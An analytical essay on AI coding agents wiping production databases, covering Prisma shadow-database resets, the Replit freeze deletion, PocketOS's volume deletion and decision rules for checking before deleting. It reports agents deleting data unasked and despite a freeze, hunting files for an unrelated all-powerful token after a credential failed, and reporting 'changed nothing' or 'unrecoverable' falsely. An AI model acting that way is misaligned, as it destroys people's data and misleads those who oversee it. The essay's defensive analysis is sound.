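A mistake with Prisma's "shadow database" can cause a harmless-looking comparison to erase an entire database. Prisma projects keep their migrations in order in a folder. To find out what structure those migrations produce, Prisma replays them all in a temporary second database, called the shadow database, and examines the result. Prisma's *About the shadow database* describes this process. Prisma normally creates and deletes the shadow database automatically, but some hosting companies don't let programs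 create databases. Their customers have to create one by hand and give Prisma its address, for instance in the `.env` file.

Prisma resets that database before it replays the migrations, because anything left over would distort the result. According to Madden, it does this without asking for confirmation. A developer on a hosted service may have two addresses in the same format on neighbouring lines, one for a database that Prisma should preserve and one for a database it will empty. The company behind Prisma warns developers not to use the same address for both, as that might delete all their data.

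At the end of July 2026, a developer reported on Reddit that an agent had run a command on production that was meant for a test copy. The agent was Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, a model Anthropic had just released. *Incident 1676* (2026), an entry in the AI Incident Database's public catalogue of harm attributed to AI systems, dates the event to 28 July. The developer's account is the only source, and the catalogue's editors use "reportedly" in the entry's title.

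Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. It's my fault"), retells the incident more fully on a Russian security news site. The developer was reworking the pages of a personal website that compared software tools. The developer had connected the agent directly to the site's live database at Supabase, a hosting company, and let it run commands and fix problems with the database's structure on its own. The agent ran `prisma migrate diff`, which compares two versions of a database's structure, and gave the production address as the shadow database. Prisma emptied production and began to rebuild it from the project's migrations.

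The reset affected all 22 tables. The site lost nearly 130 entries about tools, 21 comparison set-ups, and its users, reviews and likes. Prisma didn't recreate the tables for blog posts and access keys because the migrations folder was out of date and didn't include them. The agent soon noticed something was wrong, stopped, and told the developer that it had destroyed the database. The developer recovered or rebuilt most of the content from backups and other copies.

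According to Antipov's headline, the accident happened because an agent confused production with a test environment. That is possible, but his article quotes only what the agent wrote after the damage. The agent may equally have known that the address was production's but not what Prisma does to a shadow database.

That second explanation fits a similar loss at Wisp, a company that sells blog-publishing software. Wisp's *How to Forensically Investigate a Database Wipe* reconstructs it from the log that Claude Code saved on a developer's machine. The agent was working in a spare copy of the project folder, where somebody had left a `.env` file with production credentials after an earlier debugging session. Those credentials had full owner rights. The agent ran `prisma migrate diff` with the production database's address as both the database to compare and the shadow database.

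Shortly before running the command, the agent had written "Read-only checks only: no edits, no writes." Afterwards it reported that production was healthy and that it had changed nothing. According to the log, the command ran at 14:32:39. The oldest account in the emptied database dated from 14:33:51, when a customer logged in again and the website treated them as new. Because the two times come from separate records and are 72 seconds apart, this is one of the better-documented cases, although Wisp also uses the article to advertise its product.

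The agent got production's address from the leftover file, and it knew the address was production's, since its command referred to it as `$PROD`. Wisp's *How to Give Claude Code Production Access Without Destroying Your Database* says the agent "had no way to know" that the difference between environments mattered, but the label suggests otherwise. The article's better explanation is that the word "diff" implies only a comparison. The agent meant to read from production, but it put production's address in the part of the command that tells Prisma where to delete data.

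People also make this mistake, so the agents' errors can't be put down entirely to the way language models reason. In *Production database dropped by shadow-database-url mistake*, a post on the support forum of Railway, another hosting company, azarapersi describes running the same command with the address of a live business's database, which had 66 migrations and no backups. In *Production Data Loss*, yura250292 (2026) reports the same accident on 22 May 2026 without saying whether a person or an agent ran the command. Railway told both that it couldn't restore the data. A third customer, in *Production Postgres tables missing after Prisma shadow DB command*, asked the company for any remaining traces that might help rebuild the records.

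### Two environments and one database

Unlike the tea shop, Jason Lemkin's app had no staging database that a misdirected command should have reached. Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for people who build software companies, was creating the app with Replit's agent in July 2025. Fortune reported that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a freeze, meaning that nothing was supposed to change.

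A command meant for a test copy can reach production without the agent connecting to the wrong database, because the development and live versions of an app may share one. SaaStr later explained that its team had never imagined that two versions of the app would share "the same single database", and that the agent had direct access to production data during development. Replit's announcement of the fix, which the news aggregator PulseAugur reproduces in part, confirms that until then Replit's apps normally used one database for both development and live customer data. In a thread on the company's forum, *How Do Deployments Affect Production Postgres Data?*, a user describes finding this out by accident, when somebody signed up in the development version and the new account appeared in the production data.

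With that arrangement, the agent could not have deleted development data without also deleting live data. Checking the address would not have revealed the problem, because the agent would have found the one it expected. "Development" described only the copy of the program that the agent was working on, not the records that the program used.

The shared database doesn't explain why the agent deleted anything. SaaStr counted eleven warnings in capital letters telling the agent not to make changes, and nobody had asked for a deletion. When Lemkin questioned it, the agent wrote that it had panicked after a query returned no results, but a language model's explanation of its own past behaviour is weak evidence. The agent also told him he couldn't recover the data, but he then recovered it himself. With separate test and production databases, the agent would still have disobeyed him, but he would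 have lost only test data.

Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, wrote that an agent "in development deleted data from the production database" and that this should never be possible. Within days the company announced that it would automatically separate development and production databases. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* reported that the feature was in a trial phase and would apply to new apps. Replit now tells customers that an app gets its own production database when its owner publishes it. The development and production databases now run on different systems.

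The separation led to a new misunderstanding. In *The Replit Agent can't remember the database architecture*, a user complains that the agent kept assuming development and production shared one database, even though the user had documented the new arrangement in every way they could think of. The agent eventually acknowledged that it had been writing to the development database and that the data would not reach production. This mistake is the reverse of the Replit accident and much less dangerous, because live data was unchanged. It suggests that an agent can keep relying on outdated information about a system even when the project documents the correct information.

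Users can also undo the separation. In *No longer a way to keep PROD and DEV databases in sync*, one user finds two databases annoying during rapid development and asks how to go back to the old way. Another suggests entering the development database's address in production's settings. If an owner does this, the live app runs on the development database, and the next request to clear the test data will delete customers' records.

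### The right command for another place

Most of these commands would have been correct in the environment the agent apparently thought it was in. `terraform destroy` is the normal way to remove a set of duplicates. Overriding a data-loss warning is routine on a development database, and a shadow database is meant to be emptied. The same was true at PocketOS, a maker of software for car-rental firms, where an agent deleted live data after guessing that the deletion would affect only staging (Jacobs, 2026, *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*).

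The evidence of what the agent believed varies by case. Grigorev's agent gave its reason before it acted, and that reason made sense for the duplicates. In the Wisp case, the log is evidence that the agent was mistaken about the command rather than the environment. For the 87 tables and the Supabase site, we infer the agent's belief from the command, since a competent agent would hardly have chosen it knowing both which environment it would affect and what it would do.

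An agent can make this kind of error even if it writes commands well and has a good record in the test environment. If Dina's agent has reset staging correctly twenty times with the same script, those runs show that the script works, but not which address it will pick up on the next run.

The tools differed in what they showed a person before deleting anything. Terraform lists the resources it is about to delete and normally waits for a "yes", so the course platform's database would have been on the list that evening, although Grigorev's timeline mentions an option that skips the wait. Prisma empties a shadow database without showing such a list. The warning that Madden quotes from Prisma's push command mentions data loss but doesn't name the database at risk.

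## Why does a working credential mislead an agent?

When Dina's reset script reaches production by mistake, the database server runs it because her credential is valid there too. The server checks that the credential is genuine and that its holder may delete tables in this database. It doesn't check what Dina wanted or whether the database is a test copy. An accepted command therefore shows only that someone once gave the credential permission for that kind of action in that database.

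People grant permissions in advance to cover months of work, but a request like "reset the database" concerns one database on one day. Dina can delete tables in both of the shop's databases because she may need to do so in either one at some point. An agent therefore can't use her credential to work out which one she means today.

Acceptance can be good evidence of the environment, though, which makes it harder to ignore. Suppose the agent thinks there is an 80% chance that an address leads to staging, and the server there accepts its credential. If the agent knows that the credential opens only staging, it can conclude that it has reached staging. If it knows that the credential opens both databases, it should stay at 80%, because production would have accepted the credential too. If it thinks the two kinds of credential are equally likely, its confidence should rise to about 89%. Out of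 100 such cases, 80 lead to staging and all of those succeed, while 20 lead to production and half of those succeed, so 80 of the 90 successes are staging. The reasoning is sound, but the tea shop's credential opens both databases, so it would have worked on production too, and the agent's nine-point gain in confidence is unwarranted.

An agent can also mistakenly assume that the system would reject a command aimed at the wrong environment, which gives it less reason to check the target itself. This seems to have happened at PocketOS, which makes car-rental software.

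### Nine seconds at PocketOS

Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, describes the loss from the company's side in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. PocketOS's customers use its software to handle reservations and payments and to keep track of their cars. Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* dates his post to 25 April 2026, and the deletion happened the afternoon before. The agent was Cursor, a coding program, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS kept its systems at Railway, a hosting company.

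The agent was doing a routine task in staging when it met what Crane calls a credential mismatch. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, the storage space that holds a database's files. Crane doesn't explain which credentials didn't match, or why deleting a volume would help. One possible reason is that some databases save their password with their data when they first start, so if somebody later changes the password in the settings, the two no longer match. Developers often fix this on a test copy by deleting the storage and starting again.

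To delete the volume, the agent needed a token that Railway would accept, so it searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created this token so that PocketOS could add and remove custom domains, the web addresses attached to its services. He writes that Railway never warned him that the token could do anything else in his account, including delete volumes, and that he would not have stored it if he had known.

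The agent then sent Railway a single request containing the token, an instruction to delete a volume, and the volume's identifier, a string of letters and digits beginning `3d2c42fb`. The request did not contain the word "staging" or "production". Railway deleted the volume, which held the production database, without asking for confirmation. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds.

The backups that PocketOS could see were deleted too, because Railway stored them on the volume they were meant to protect. The newest copy Crane could still use was three months old. On Saturday morning, people came to collect cars from rental offices that had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping his customers rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

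When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and hadn't checked whether the environments shared the volume. As with Replit's agent, this account is weak evidence of what led to the command. Crane treats it as a confession, a word that several programmers on the online forum Hacker News objected to. The guess is at least consistent with the rest of the incident, since an agent working in staging had no evident reason to delete production data.

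Crane expected a barrier that didn't exist, and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, seems to have expected one too. Crane quotes Cooper's first reply as "Oh my. That 1000% shouldn't be possible." If Cooper meant that Railway would normally stop such a request, he had made much the same assumption as the agent.

### Whether anybody asked for a deletion

Crane writes that the agent acted "entirely on its own initiative" and quotes its output, "you never asked me to delete anything". Railway also says nobody told the agent to delete a database, and the technology news site Techzine reports that the agent acted without explicit instructions.

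*AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, gives a different version. According to its summary, the agent misinterpreted a routine task, which could suggest that the task involved deletion. The summary is labelled "AI generated", so Crane's statement is the better source. Jacobs disagrees with Crane on another point, writing that PocketOS used the agent on live infrastructure rather than strictly in a test environment. Both descriptions could be true, because an agent with a staging task and a token for the whole account can reach live systems at any time.

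The PocketOS deletion is therefore not a simple wrong-target error. Crane hadn't asked for any deletion, so deleting any volume would have been wrong, whereas Dina asks for a reset and the agent empties the wrong database. Crane's agent was overeager in Anthropic's sense. If its explanation is accurate, it also missed the target it had chosen, and without that second error Crane would have lost a staging volume instead.

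There is also a dispute about which mode the agent was running in. A Hacker News commenter quotes a later post in which Crane says it was in Cursor's Plan Mode, which Cursor markets as read-only until the user approves a plan. If so, that restriction failed as well. In his main statement, Crane complains of earlier failures in Plan Mode but doesn't say he was using it this time.

### What the token allowed

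Mahmoud Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The request carried a valid token, so Railway's interface treated it like the same request from a person's terminal or an automated script. The interface had always worked that way, and many customers' scripts depended on that behavior.

Abdelwahab and Crane disagree about whether Crane could have had a safer token. Crane writes that Railway's tokens can't be limited by operation, environment or resource, and that every token is in effect all-powerful. Abdelwahab lists four kinds of access. An account token covers everything the customer has, a workspace token covers one team's area, and a project token covers one project or a single environment within it. The fourth is a login for outside programs, with detailed permissions that the user approves. PocketOS's token was an account token,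 the broadest kind. Abdelwahab concedes that the page for creating tokens didn't make the choice clear and that the easiest route led to more access than the work required.

Abdelwahab's list contradicts what Crane says about environments, but Crane's complaint about operations mostly holds. The first three kinds of token differ in where they work, not in what they can do there, and Abdelwahab mentions no ordinary token that could change domains but not delete volumes.

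A project token might not have protected PocketOS. Companies attach custom domains mainly to the service their customers visit, which is production. If Crane had limited the token to the environment where he needed it, he would probably have chosen production, and the agent could still have used the token to delete the production volume.

Crane already had lawyers involved and Abdelwahab had customers to reassure, so both had reasons to tell the story their way. But they agree that the token was genuine, that it was unrelated to the task, and that Railway accepted it.

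PocketOS got its data back. Railway keeps separate copies at another site in case of hardware failure or disaster, and Abdelwahab writes that the company recovered the database with all the customer's data. The backups had looked lost because deleting the volume also removed them from view. Financial Express reports that Crane later confirmed the recovery. Techzine writes that PocketOS couldn't fully recover the data from recent months, which matches Crane's first statement but not the later ones. On 1 May, Railway's *Undoable volume deletes, standard SSH, auto-deploy toggle* (2026) announced that customers could now undo such deletions for 48 hours, as they already could for volumes deleted through the website.

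### Searching for a credential that works

Anthropic describes a similar search in the incident log behind its post on Claude Code. An agent that ran into a login error partway through a task searched settings and files for other tokens instead of asking the user for access. The company's checking program now blocks this because a token the agent finds may belong to a different task. Anthropic doesn't say whether the agent found a token or what it would have done with one. The log also includes an agent that attempted migrations on a production database, but Anthropic gives no details of how it got in.

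Credentials are often easy to find. One Hacker News commenter limited Claude Code to certain folders, then asked it to look for its own access key, and it found the key within a couple of minutes. Crane's token was in an ordinary file.

A login error has at least two explanations. The agent may have the right address but an outdated password, in which case it needs a newer one. Or it may have staging's password but production's address, in which case the server was right to refuse it. That refusal may be the only sign that the agent is in the wrong environment, and the sign disappears if the agent finds a stronger credential that production accepts.

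An agent that tries credentials until one works also tends to end up with the most powerful one. Suppose Dina's laptop holds a token that reads product photographs, a token that sends the newsletter, and the owner's token, left over from a repair last year, which controls everything in the shop's cloud account. The agent needs to delete a volume, and the first two tokens fail. The owner's token works, but it would work for almost any command on almost any resource, so of the three tokens, its success is the weakest evidence of which environment the agent is in.

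An agent can check a token harmlessly by using it to read the environment's name. But if its first request is the deletion, it doesn't learn that the token works until the data is gone. Crane quotes only the deletion request, so it isn't clear whether the agent had used the token earlier, for example to find the volume's identifier.

### The confused deputy

The general problem is much older than language models. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a slightly altered story from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Customers used a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run. They could name a file for the compiler to write debugging notes in. Tymshare also wanted the compiler to record statistics about its own use in a file in the compiler's home directory, so the company gave the compiler a licence to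 write to any file in that directory.

The customers' billing records were in the same directory. One customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. The compiler had permission to write there, so the operating system let it overwrite the bills.

Hardy argues that the code that wrote the notes was correct until Tymshare added the licence. After that, the compiler could write some files because the customer could write them, and others because of its own licence. When it opened a file, it had no way to specify which of the two authorities to use. Hardy called it a confused deputy because it acted for two masters and couldn't keep their powers separate.

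The obvious repairs didn't work well. The compiler couldn't refuse all writes to its home directory, since some customers had legitimate reasons to write there, and it couldn't keep a list of sensitive files, because the list would change. Tymshare added a way for programs to choose between two authorities before opening a file, but some programs soon needed more than two. Each new rule either created a security hole or broke a program that had worked. Hardy's last written version of the conditions for opening a file contained fourteen instances of "and" or "or".

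He preferred to give the compiler what he called a capability, which both identifies a file and gives permission to write to it. The customer would supply a capability for the file that should receive the notes, and the compiler would hold its own for the statistics file. A customer with no right to the billing file would have no capability for it, and typing the file's name would achieve nothing. The blog Habitat Chronicles (2017) quotes his short version of the principle, "don't separate designation from authority", where designation means picking out a resource, as a file name or a volume's identifier does.

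*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) turns the maxim into two conditions. The first is "No Ambient Authority". Authority is ambient when a program uses it without selecting it. Tymshare's compiler had ambient authority because it only named a file, and the operating system looked up whether to allow access. If the compiler had to choose a key for each file, it could use one key for its own records and the customer's key for the customer's notes.

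Miller and colleagues argue that being able to choose a credential isn't enough, because a program could try every credential it has until one works. That program risks becoming a confused deputy even though it can tell its credentials apart. To be safe, it has to remember what each credential is for, perhaps by labelling it on arrival. They point out that it can do this only if it knows the circumstances in which it received the credential.

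Their second condition, "No Designation Without Authority", means the labels don't have to be perfect. Nobody can name a resource without also handing over the permission to use it, so the name and the permission always arrive in the same request. When they arrive separately, a program has to match them up and can pair a name with the wrong permission.

The PocketOS agent combined a volume's identifier, which gave no permissions, with a token that gave permission for everything and would have worked with any identifier in the account. It took the token from a file about domains, and Crane doesn't mention where it got the identifier. Crane had created the token to manage domains, but only the people at PocketOS knew that.

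The compiler and the agent both used permission granted for one job to do another, but the cases differ. Miller and colleagues define a confused deputy as one that somebody has manipulated. The customer manipulated the compiler with the billing file, but nobody manipulated this agent. The compiler also never chose its licence, while the agent looked for a token and put it in the request. In Miller and colleagues' terms, Railway's tokens are more like keys than ambient authority.

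Ambient authority better describes some of the accidents with default contexts. When Dina's agent cleared jobs from the wrong cluster, it chose neither the address nor the credential, because `kubectl` took both from her saved settings. The two did come together, but they were for the cluster Dina had in mind that morning.

### A token for one staging volume

If Crane had followed Hardy's principle and given the agent a token that named a single staging volume, the agent couldn't have combined it with another identifier, because the token itself would determine which volume the request applied to. Crane's statement doesn't give enough information to tell whether this would have saved the production data.

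Either staging and production had separate volumes and the agent used production's identifier by mistake, or both environments used the same volume. Hacker News commenter dpark argues that they shared a volume, and adds that a token limited to staging could presumably have deleted it anyway, because it was part of staging. The agent's remark that it hadn't checked whether the environments shared the volume fits this reading but doesn't establish it. Abdelwahab refers only to "a production volume" and describes Railway's environments as a way to stop an action in one from reaching another.

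The two readings give different results for the narrower tokens that Crane might have stored:

| Token the agent might have found | If each environment has its own volume | If both share one volume |
|---|---|---|
| Everything in the account, as happened | Production data deleted | Production data deleted |
| Everything in production | Production data deleted | Production data deleted |
| Everything in staging | Request refused | Production data probably deleted |
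| Domains only | Request refused | Request refused |
| One staging volume, with permission to delete it | Staging data deleted | Production data deleted |

The token for domains works best because it can't delete anything, even though it names no volume. Hardy's principle ensures that a request reaches the resource the token names, but not that the resource is expendable. If production runs on the "staging" volume, a token that names that volume exactly still leads to the live data. A volume shared by staging and production would resemble Replit's old shared database.

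Even with separate volumes, the agent would have deleted staging's data without being asked. That would have done PocketOS much less harm, but Crane still hadn't wanted it. A token could prevent the deletion only by leaving out the permission to delete, and then the agent couldn't do a reset when asked.

The narrow token also has to be the only one the agent can find. In Crane's account, the trouble began when a credential failed. Even if that credential had been a token for one staging volume, the account token would still have been in its unrelated file for the agent to find. Giving each environment its own credential, a common remedy, has the same weakness when a broader credential is stored on the same machine.

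Someone also has to label the token correctly. If Dina's colleague creates a token for the production database and saves it as "staging", the token still both designates a database and grants authority over it, but an agent that uses it will empty production. And if Dina has given the agent one token for `shop` and another for `shop_staging`, the agent still has to decide which she means by "the database", though it now chooses from a list of tokens instead of a list of names. That is some improvement, because Dina can specify the database by handing over only the staging token when she makes the request, even if her wording is ambiguous.

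This works less well when nobody knows beforehand what a cleanup should delete. An agent has to look at every branch to find the unused ones, and it needs permission to delete branches that Dina hasn't yet thought about. She could let it read everything and then give it permission to delete each branch she approves, but that would take another exchange.

If a system gave an agent a new token for each trial database the agent created, valid only for that database, the agent could delete everything it had made but nothing that belonged to a colleague. It wouldn't have to guess which leftover databases were its own.

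Hardy expected all these separate permissions to add a lot of overhead, but they didn't. His capability-based systems were usually smaller than comparable ones because one mechanism replaced several others. He had designed them around capabilities from the start, though, and he warned that adding capabilities to a conventional system sometimes combined the disadvantages of both. A company that rents its database, storage and code repository from three suppliers is also adding capabilities to conventional systems, and it can't make its tokens narrower than each supplier allows. Crane had not realised how broad his token was.

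## When should an agent check or ask before it deletes?

A narrower token reduces how many databases Dina's agent could damage, but the agent still has to decide when it knows enough to delete one. It can run the reset at once, look for more evidence itself, or ask her. A read-only check, such as counting the customers in the open database, takes a few seconds and changes nothing. A question takes a few minutes, because Dina has to stop her work, read it and perhaps look something up, but a mistake could take up weeks of her time.

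The agent should delete only when the remaining risk costs less than a check or a question would. To estimate the risk, it takes each wrong candidate, multiplies the probability of hitting it by the loss that would follow, and adds up the results:

p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + ... < c

Here p is the probability of hitting a particular wrong candidate, L is the loss if that happens, and c is the time the check or question takes. Suppose Dina asks for "the trial database" to be emptied, and the agent is 87% sure which one she means. There is a 12% chance of hitting a colleague's trial copy, which would take 20 minutes to rebuild, and a 1% chance of hitting production, which would take 10,000 minutes. The colleague's copy adds 2.4 minutes to the sum and production adds 100, so an agent that considers only the most likely mistake leaves out most of the expected loss.

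The formula assumes that a question or check removes the whole risk. If it removes only part of the risk, the agent should weigh the burden of asking or checking against that part alone.

### From calendar windows to deletions

The idea is older than language models that run commands. Eric Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) describes LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that read a user's email and guessed whether the user would want to schedule a meeting. LookOut could do nothing, ask, or open the calendar and fill in an appointment. Horvitz gave each outcome a value between 0 and 1, depending on whether the user wanted the service. He then weighted the values by probability, so that the expected value of acting is

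p × u(A,G) + (1 − p) × u(A,¬G)

where p is the probability that the user wants the service, u(A,G) is the value of acting when they do, and u(A,¬G) is the value of acting when they don't. Asking and doing nothing have formulas of the same shape. Asking is usually a little worse than acting if the user wants the service and better if they don't. On a graph, the three options are straight lines that cross, and the crossings give two thresholds. LookOut does nothing below the lower one, asks between the two, and acts above the upper one.

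Deletions fall under the upper threshold, where asking and acting are equally good. If a question takes c minutes, a wrong deletion loses L minutes, and p is the probability that the deletion is right, the threshold is where (1 − p) × L = c. With a 5-minute question and a 10,000-minute loss, the agent has to be 99.95% sure before it acts. With a 10-minute loss, 50% is enough. LookOut could act on a guess because its mistakes only put an unwanted calendar on the screen.

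Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply the same reasoning to language-model agents, weighing the likely benefit of asking a question against the effort the user needs to answer it. They call fixed confidence thresholds brittle because people have to tune them for each task. An agent that always acts at 95% confidence would be too cautious with a folder of temporary files and reckless with production. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) also separates final actions from those the user can correct. Emptying staging can usually be corrected because developers can reload the sample records.

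### A 3% chance of production

Suppose Dina's agent has concluded that she means staging, but thinks there is a 3% chance that her reset script would reach production. Rebuilding production would take 10,000 minutes, about four weeks of full-time work. If the agent showed Dina the address, she could find out for certain which copy it belongs to in 5 minutes. A read-only check would take 0.1 minutes. Other mistakes would take too little time to fix to matter here.

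Acting at once costs 0.03 × 10,000 = 300 minutes on average, so it is far better to ask.

A check might take even less time than a question, but checks can be wrong. Suppose that a check wrongly indicates staging 5% of the time when the target is production, and is never wrong when the target is staging. Out of a million such resets, 970,000 would reach staging and pass the check. The other 30,000 would reach production, and 1,500 of those would pass too. A reset that passes the check then has a 1,500 in 971,500 chance of reaching production, or about 0.15%. The average loss is still about 15 minutes, which is more than a question takes.

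A second check whose errors are independent of the first's would let through only 75 of those 1,500. The average loss would fall to about 0.8 minutes, and the agent should no longer interrupt Dina. A third independent check would still be worth its six seconds if the agent had one, but a fourth would not.

| Evidence so far | Chance of production | Average loss if the agent acts | Is a 5-minute question worth it? |
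|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 3% | 300 minutes | Yes |
| One reassuring check | 0.15% | 15 minutes | Yes |
| Two checks that read the same settings file | 0.15% | 15 minutes | Yes |
| Two checks, where the second repeats half of the first one's mistakes | 0.08% | 8 minutes | Yes |
| Two independent checks | 0.008% | 0.8 minutes | No |

Checking twice whether an environment is production doesn't make a deletion safer if both checks read the same settings file, because an error in that file would make both checks wrong.

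The best plan here is for the agent to run two independent checks and ask Dina only if one of them points to production. Including the remaining risk, this comes to about 1.1 minutes per reset, compared with 5 minutes for asking every time. The agent would ask her in about 3 resets out of 100. If it has only one independent check, it may as well ask her straight away.

### Checks that don't repeat the mistake

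A check helps most when it doesn't depend on the clue that may have misled the agent. If the agent chose a database because of its name, the name can't also confirm the choice. The contents and activity of a database are better evidence, although each can mislead in its own way:

| Check | Independent of a wrong name or label? | When production could look like a test copy |
|---|---|---|
| Host name (the name of the server) | Only if it comes from the open connection and the agent knows production's host from another source | Both copies are on one server |
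| Row counts | Yes | The shop is new and has few customers |
| Recent writes | Yes | It is three in the morning and nobody is ordering |
| Creation date | Yes | Somebody moved production to a new server last week |
| Who else is connected | Yes | The website connects only when a customer visits |

The host name is the least useful of these in the tea shop, because `shop` and `shop_staging` share a server. The creation date is most useful when an agent believes it made the database itself, because it can't have made one that is older than its session. A recent date proves less, since a colleague's agent may have created the database the same morning.

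Two checks that don't rely on a label can still fail for the same reason. In the week before the tea shop opens, production has few rows and few recent writes because the shop hasn't opened, so both checks wrongly suggest a test database. The agent could get separate evidence by looking up which database the public website is set to use, provided it reads this from the website's hosting account and not from Dina's laptop.

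The agent should also run its check with the reset script's own connection settings. If it counts 30 invented customers at the address in `.env`, but the script uses the address set in the terminal, the count may come from a different database. The agent should run the check immediately before the deletion, in case somebody changes the settings in between.

An agent that means to empty staging can empty production instead if its connection starts there. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, gave agents running on small models tasks on an invented shop's databases, including vague requests to clean up or reset staging. One of the systems they tested, Valkey, keeps its data in numbered databases, and every connection starts in number 0, where the researchers had put production. In the default set-up, agents lost protected data in Valkey in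 57 trials. In 23 of these, the agent meant to empty staging but emptied production, because it used a command that empties the current database. In another 15, it used a command that empties every database.

The agents had a read-only tool that listed the names and sizes of everything stored. The list can show that staging exists, but an agent also needs to know which database its session has open. It could check this by counting the records in the current database just before emptying it.

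### What only the user knows

No check on the server can reveal what Dina meant by "the database". *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that chooses between acting, asking the user, and verifying facts with read-only tools. It generates several interpretations of what the user wants and predicts the agent's next action under each. If the actions differ, it asks the user. If they agree but the right action is still uncertain, it uses the read-only tools to look for evidence.

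In the tea shop, the right command depends on whether Dina means staging or production. If her notes don't make that clear, the agent should ask her, then check for itself where the script connects. Li and colleagues ask before checking because the answer can determine what needs to be checked.

They also classified 19,022 steps from tau-bench, a test in which agents serve simulated customers of shops and airlines. In 89.1% of cases the missing information was in the system, such as a booking record or a rule, and in 10.9% the customer had it. These shares may differ for cleanups, and they measure how often each kind of fact is missing, not how much it matters. Dina may need to supply only one fact in the whole job, but if the agent gets that one wrong, the others are no use.

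The system completed 28.17% of tasks on average, 4.57 percentage points more than the best earlier method, and took about two fewer steps. The agent was a small model, which may partly explain the low success rate.

### What agents do when several items fit

Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, came closest to testing the rule on requests like Dina's. They built 69 routine jobs, such as deleting stale branches or clearing an expired file out of storage, and wrote 32 versions of each request. The versions varied in how clearly they stated the action, how exactly they named the target, and how far a mistake would spread, while the files, the tools and the correct result stayed the same. In the vaguest versions, a phrase like "the old one" could refer to several objects. The researchers tested Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode with different models, for five combinations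 in all. They switched off permission prompts, but an agent could still stop and ask.

In 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs where agents acted, they changed the wrong object, did more than the job required, or both. Because the figure includes both kinds of error, it overstates how often agents chose the wrong target, which happened mainly because of vague naming. Agents were almost as willing to act when the wording placed the job on a shared or production system. Under the decision rule, they should have been far more cautious because the potential loss was much larger. Their willingness might be partly excusable if they judged the danger from the files, since only the wording had changed.

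In *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents*, Babu and Indukuri (2026) gave five models 60 office tasks, including one to delete an old launch plan when several existed. With four of the six methods tested, the models had to act, and they always chose the right tool but used it on the wrong item in 24% to 26% of runs. A fifth method let the model act only if one candidate was a strong match and clearly ahead of the next, and otherwise the model could ask or hold back. With this method the models never acted on the wrong item, but the share of tasks completed fell from about 74% to 31.7%.

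The fifth method held back in 68.3% of runs, although a model that always acted would have been wrong in only 26%. Babu and Indukuri report no unnecessary questions, but they looked for them only in tasks with a single plausible candidate. Under the decision rule, 68 questions in 100 runs, at 5 minutes each, take 340 minutes and prevent 26 mistakes, so the caution is worthwhile if an average mistake does more harm than losing about 13 minutes. Asking this often would be excessive before opening a document but easily justified before deleting a customer database.

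Training can teach a model when to ask, at least if the model can see all the candidates. Khebour and Krishnaswamy (2026), in *When to Ask, When to Answer*, used shopping conversations in which a customer refers to an item and the model receives a list of the items that fit. Before training on examples of ideal behaviour, a seven-billion-parameter model asked something in 51.9% of the clear cases and asked nothing in 73.9% of the ambiguous ones. Most of its questions were offers, for instance to add something to the cart. After the training, it asked in every ambiguous case and in no clear one.

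The task made this easier than it sounds, because clear cases had only one item on the list. The scoring gave 1 point for the right item and took away 1 for a wrong one and 0.1 for each question. Under this scoring, a question that settles the matter is worth asking when the chance of a wrong answer exceeds 5%. For Dina's production database, the threshold is 0.05%, so a model that learned when to ask in the shopping game could still accept a risk of wrong deletion a hundred times too high.

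Larger agents with more tools often search when they could ask. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested five models in four harnesses, the programs that run a model and its tools. When the instructions left out which source or item a task concerned, success fell from 76.5% with full instructions to 27.8%, and the agents processed about 70% more text, perhaps because they were comparing possible sources. Averaged over all six kinds of unclear request, agents asked for clarification in 8.5% to 10.7% of runs in three harnesses and 26.6% in the fourth. All four harnesses ran the same models, so the harness affects how often an agent asks.

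Searching is sometimes better than asking. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) removed details from 500 reports of software problems and let agents question a simulated user, who could name the files that needed changing. The models almost never asked questions until the researchers required it, and even then they got the file locations in only 9% to 31% of cases. Not asking for them is often sensible, though, because an agent can find the files by reading the code. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 67% of the problems when it had the locations and 61% when it didn't. Qwen 3 Coder did slightly worse when it had them, partly because it searched again for files the user had already named.

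### Guessed probabilities, unread questions and uncertain users

An agent can't reliably know that the chance of production is 3%, but it usually doesn't need that much precision. In the worked example, a question is worthwhile at any probability above 0.05%, so the agent would still be right to ask if its estimate were sixty times too high. A check is worthwhile above about 1 in 95,000, which in practice means always running one before deleting anything valuable. Horvitz noted that designers or users can also set thresholds directly, without calculating the values behind them. Dina's team could require a question before any deletion in `shop`, whatever probability the agent estimates. Babu and Indukuri's cautious method didn't use measured probabilities either, since the models compared the candidates by following written instructions.

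This reply is weaker when the agent has missed a candidate. An agent that has never come across production gives it a probability of zero, so even a huge loss wouldn't change the result. The agent can also underestimate the loss by assuming that whatever it deletes will be test data, as the agent at PocketOS seems to have done. A fixed rule to check before every destructive action helps because it doesn't depend on the agent feeling unsure.

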